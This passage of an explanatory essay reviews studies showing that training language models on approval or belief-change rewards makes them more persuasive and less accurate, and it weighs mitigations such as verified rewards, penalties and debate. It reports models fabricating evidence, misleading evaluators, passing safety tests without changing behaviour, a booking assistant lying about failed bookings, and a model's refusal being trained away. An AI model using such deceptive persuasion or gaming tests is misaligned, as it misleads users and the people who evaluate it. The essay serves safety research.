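In March 2025, a month before the withdrawn update, OpenAI released another version of GPT-4o. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large AISI experiments on political persuasion. The March version moved people's views 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version did, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers thought the two versions were the same size and attribute the difference to the training OpenAI applied after pretraining. OpenAI hasn't published the details of that training, so nobody outside the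 company can tell whether training on human approval caused the difference.

In other comparisons from the same experiments, greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. Telling the March version to argue with facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate. Across all conditions, the average effect was 9.4 points and an average of 16.0% of claims were inaccurate.

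Most of the evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims weren't associated with extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models seem to have persuaded people by saying more, and a model that says more about a subject probably starts to run out of accurate things to say. This matters for the second premise because it means an answer can become more convincing and less true even if the false claims don't help persuade anyone.

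### Competing for an audience

Advertisers, campaigns and influencers want approval for its own sake and compete for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this competition with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. Twenty simulated people with different personalities, played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the version they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winners. Another model then checked the results for problems such as false product claims and disinformation.

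After training, problems became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of problem. In the most striking case, Qwen's trained version won 57.5% of contests against the original for the best social media post, and its rate of disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 in a set of 1,024. The exception was Llama's rate of disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though Llama also won more contests there after training.

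The paper's headline figures make the link between sales gains and deception look closer than it was. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% raised the share of misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.41%, or about one more pitch in 1,024. Under the same method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 57% but its sales barely increased, so a trade-off between honesty and sales does not explain the rise.

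El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Training on a simulated audience can therefore produce text that real people prefer, but the study is weaker evidence that they prefer it because it is misleading.

### When a persuasion score becomes the target

All these models became more convincing as a by-product of being trained for approval. A developer can also train a model for persuasion directly, and researchers' measurements of persuasion make this easier. An experiment that records each person's belief before and after a conversation produces the data needed to reward a model for changing beliefs.

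In 2021, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes warned that persuasion would be an easy skill to train. Conversations are short and their results are available immediately, so a developer can collect a huge number of examples. Barnes estimated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations between people and a model, at $20 an hour. Barnes also advised developers against training on naive customer feedback, because this would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

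Barnes also raised doubts about the warning. The beliefs people report straight after a conversation may not last a month or guide what they do. Evolution has presumably also made people hard for strangers to manipulate. Barnes estimated only a 15% chance that highly persuasive AI would arrive well before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and described such numbers as very made-up.

The AISI experiments tested the idea with far less data than Barnes imagined. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's belief. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's belief most. This made open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The smallest Llama model, which can run on a laptop, became about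 as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, which were already good persuaders.

A reward model that predicts belief change is hard to distinguish from a safety tool. Shen and colleagues proposed predicting belief change to detect harmful influence, but someone could use the same predictor to choose the most influential reply.

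Data from persuasion tests have already been used to train models. In 2024, Anthropic published a set of arguments it had used to measure how persuasive its models were, together with people's ratings of each claim before and after reading them. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used this dataset to train a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. The model at first refused to make texts more persuasive, even though it had already been modified to refuse less. The researchers overcame this by training it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it to imitate the arguments in Anthropic's data, and finally to prefer the arguments that had changed people's ratings most.

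The 835 participants read texts on ten political questions. Training the model to imitate the arguments made it 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than conspiracy training alone. Training it to prefer the most effective arguments added only 0.03. AISI found the opposite pattern, with no significant gain from imitating successful conversations but some gain from selecting for belief change. But with about 167 people in each group, the 0.03 has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.2, so Dalmiere and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both studies suggest that models can be trained to be more persuasive, but neither supports the idea that a developer can get a large effect simply by training on belief scores.

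### What a model learns from belief change alone

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, examined which tactics such training encourages. They used 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. It was supposed to use only the evidence on record, so the researchers could tell when it made something up. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

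Training raised the average change in a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, from 49 to 86 points for one small Qwen model and from 37 to 86 for another. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Other tactics also became more common, including misrepresenting real evidence and pressing the juror to change their mind. The trained models also made up more facts when asked to sell houses or give nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

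Logical argument was among the strategies associated with larger changes in belief, but so were fabrication and misrepresentation, and the reward did not distinguish between them. The models also did not always seem to identify their own fabrications as false. When the researchers later showed the models their own fabricated claims, the models accepted more of them as true the longer they had trained.

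The experiment's main weakness is that its juror is a language model. Training favoured tactics such as saying "I urge you to update your belief", which may well work on a model that has to report a number after every turn. A human juror might find it odd. The tactics that best persuade people could be less crude, or just different.

Commercial models are also given tasks that reward persuasion. Wei and colleagues cite a test from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers. The test shows that a frontier model will use such strategies in pursuit of a goal, but it doesn't show that training on persuasion caused the behavior.

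### Better raters

One reply to the argument is to hire raters who are harder to fool. If raters in the worked example accepted only 10% of wrong answers, each point of accuracy would add 0.8 points of approval instead of 0.6. But each one-point increase in the acceptance of wrong answers would still add 0.3 points. Better raters therefore increase the reward for accuracy without reducing the reward for being convincing.

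Wen and colleagues trained their evaluators and removed the least accurate, and the programmers among them could run the code. Testing tools still failed once the model had learned to pass the kind of test that people write. Researchers have rarely tried most other forms of help for raters, such as a second model that criticises the answer, on errors that training has made convincing. A critic trained on human approval might also learn to give convincing criticism instead of correct criticism.

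Experts improve evaluation when they have enough time and can check the answer independently. Their judgement also has to affect the decision to release. OpenAI released the update even though its testers had noticed something wrong. It has since promised to block a release over such concerns even when users' ratings are good.

### Rewards for verified truth

A more direct solution is to reward the model only when its answer is right, without asking people to judge it. Wen and colleagues tried this on the same two tasks, and accuracy rose while the model misled evaluators far less often. So the models were capable of becoming more accurate, even though the original training hadn't made them so.

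But approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the model learned to pick the right answer but not to explain it well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A company that competes for users might be reluctant to accept less approval in exchange.

The main limitation is that somebody has to know the answer. This approach works for a program with a complete set of tests, but only partly for a medical question with mixed evidence, and not for advice on whether to leave a job. Checking individual facts isn't enough either, since GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories when told to be accurate.

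Where no answer is available, a developer can penalise bad tactics instead. In the Old Bailey experiment, Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that a judge model found. This is a heavy penalty, because three such strategies would cancel out the reward for completely changing the stubborn juror's mind. The penalty cut the number of misaligned strategies by 55% to 72%, depending on the model and its earlier training. It also limited the gain in persuasion to between 26% and 49%, compared with about 76% and 132% without the penalty.

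Even with the penalty, the models kept distorting evidence more than they kept bullying the juror. The same judge applied the penalty and measured the improvement, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the models switching to tactics it didn't recognise. Williams and colleagues saw this happen when they removed conversations that a judge considered harmful from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

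Two milder measures did little on their own. Instructions listing the forbidden strategies, along with examples of honest persuasion, helped at first, but the models returned to those strategies as training continued. Training the models to recognise fabricated claims made them almost perfect at it but hardly changed how often they used misaligned strategies.

### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. This is appealing because it uses each model's persuasive ability to check the other's. If one model invents a statistic, its opponent gains by exposing it, so the person judging doesn't have to find every error alone.

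Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Among the studies that Wen and colleagues cite, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, and Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helps people supervise unreliable experts. But Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Khan and colleagues' finding qualifies the whole argument, because it means persuasive ability can make evaluation more accurate if both sides have it.

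Debate works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. If the two sides are equally skilled and the rater can't check either side's claims, the more accurate side has no advantage and the rater can only guess. GPT-4o was about as good at arguing for conspiracy theories as against them, which is discouraging, although those conversations included no opponent to rebut it. An opponent can disprove a claim about a text by quoting the relevant passage. Rebuttal is much harder when the dispute depends on specialist knowledge that the rater lacks, or when both models learned the same mistake from the same data.

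Length could also be a problem in debates. A model can make ten doubtful claims in the space its opponent needs to refute two, and people seem to be persuaded by the number of claims. Strict length limits would help, as would letting the rater ask for evidence on a single claim and decide the debate on that.

Even if debate helps in training, it doesn't improve feedback from ordinary users, who talk to one model at a time, with no opposing model to challenge its answers.

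### Keeping persuasion scores out of training

A developer can measure persuasion without training on the results. This is worth doing because it removes the most direct incentive for a model to become more persuasive and has almost no downside. An indirect incentive remains, since training on approval rewards convincing answers whether or not anyone has measured persuasion.

Scores can also influence a model without entering its training data. If a company trains ten versions that differ in how convincing they are and releases the one users prefer, it will tend to release a convincing one. AISI's chatbot similarly became more persuasive by choosing among replies it could already write. A company's own rule also doesn't bind others who download its data, as happened with Anthropic's.

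A model trained to get a *low* persuasion score may learn to do well on the test without changing its behaviour elsewhere. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into training, their models did better on tests for sycophancy and toxicity but still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. A persuasion test stays informative for longer if developers keep some of its questions secret and don't repeatedly adjust the model to pass it.

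The most useful precaution is not to rely on a single approval score. Developers can give raters questions with known answers and separately report how many wrong answers the raters accept before and after training. In the worked example, the rise in approval from 72% to 78% looks like progress, but acceptance of wrong answers also rises, from 30% to 50%. The study by Wen and colleagues took about 150 hours of human work, a small expense for a company about to release a model to millions of people.
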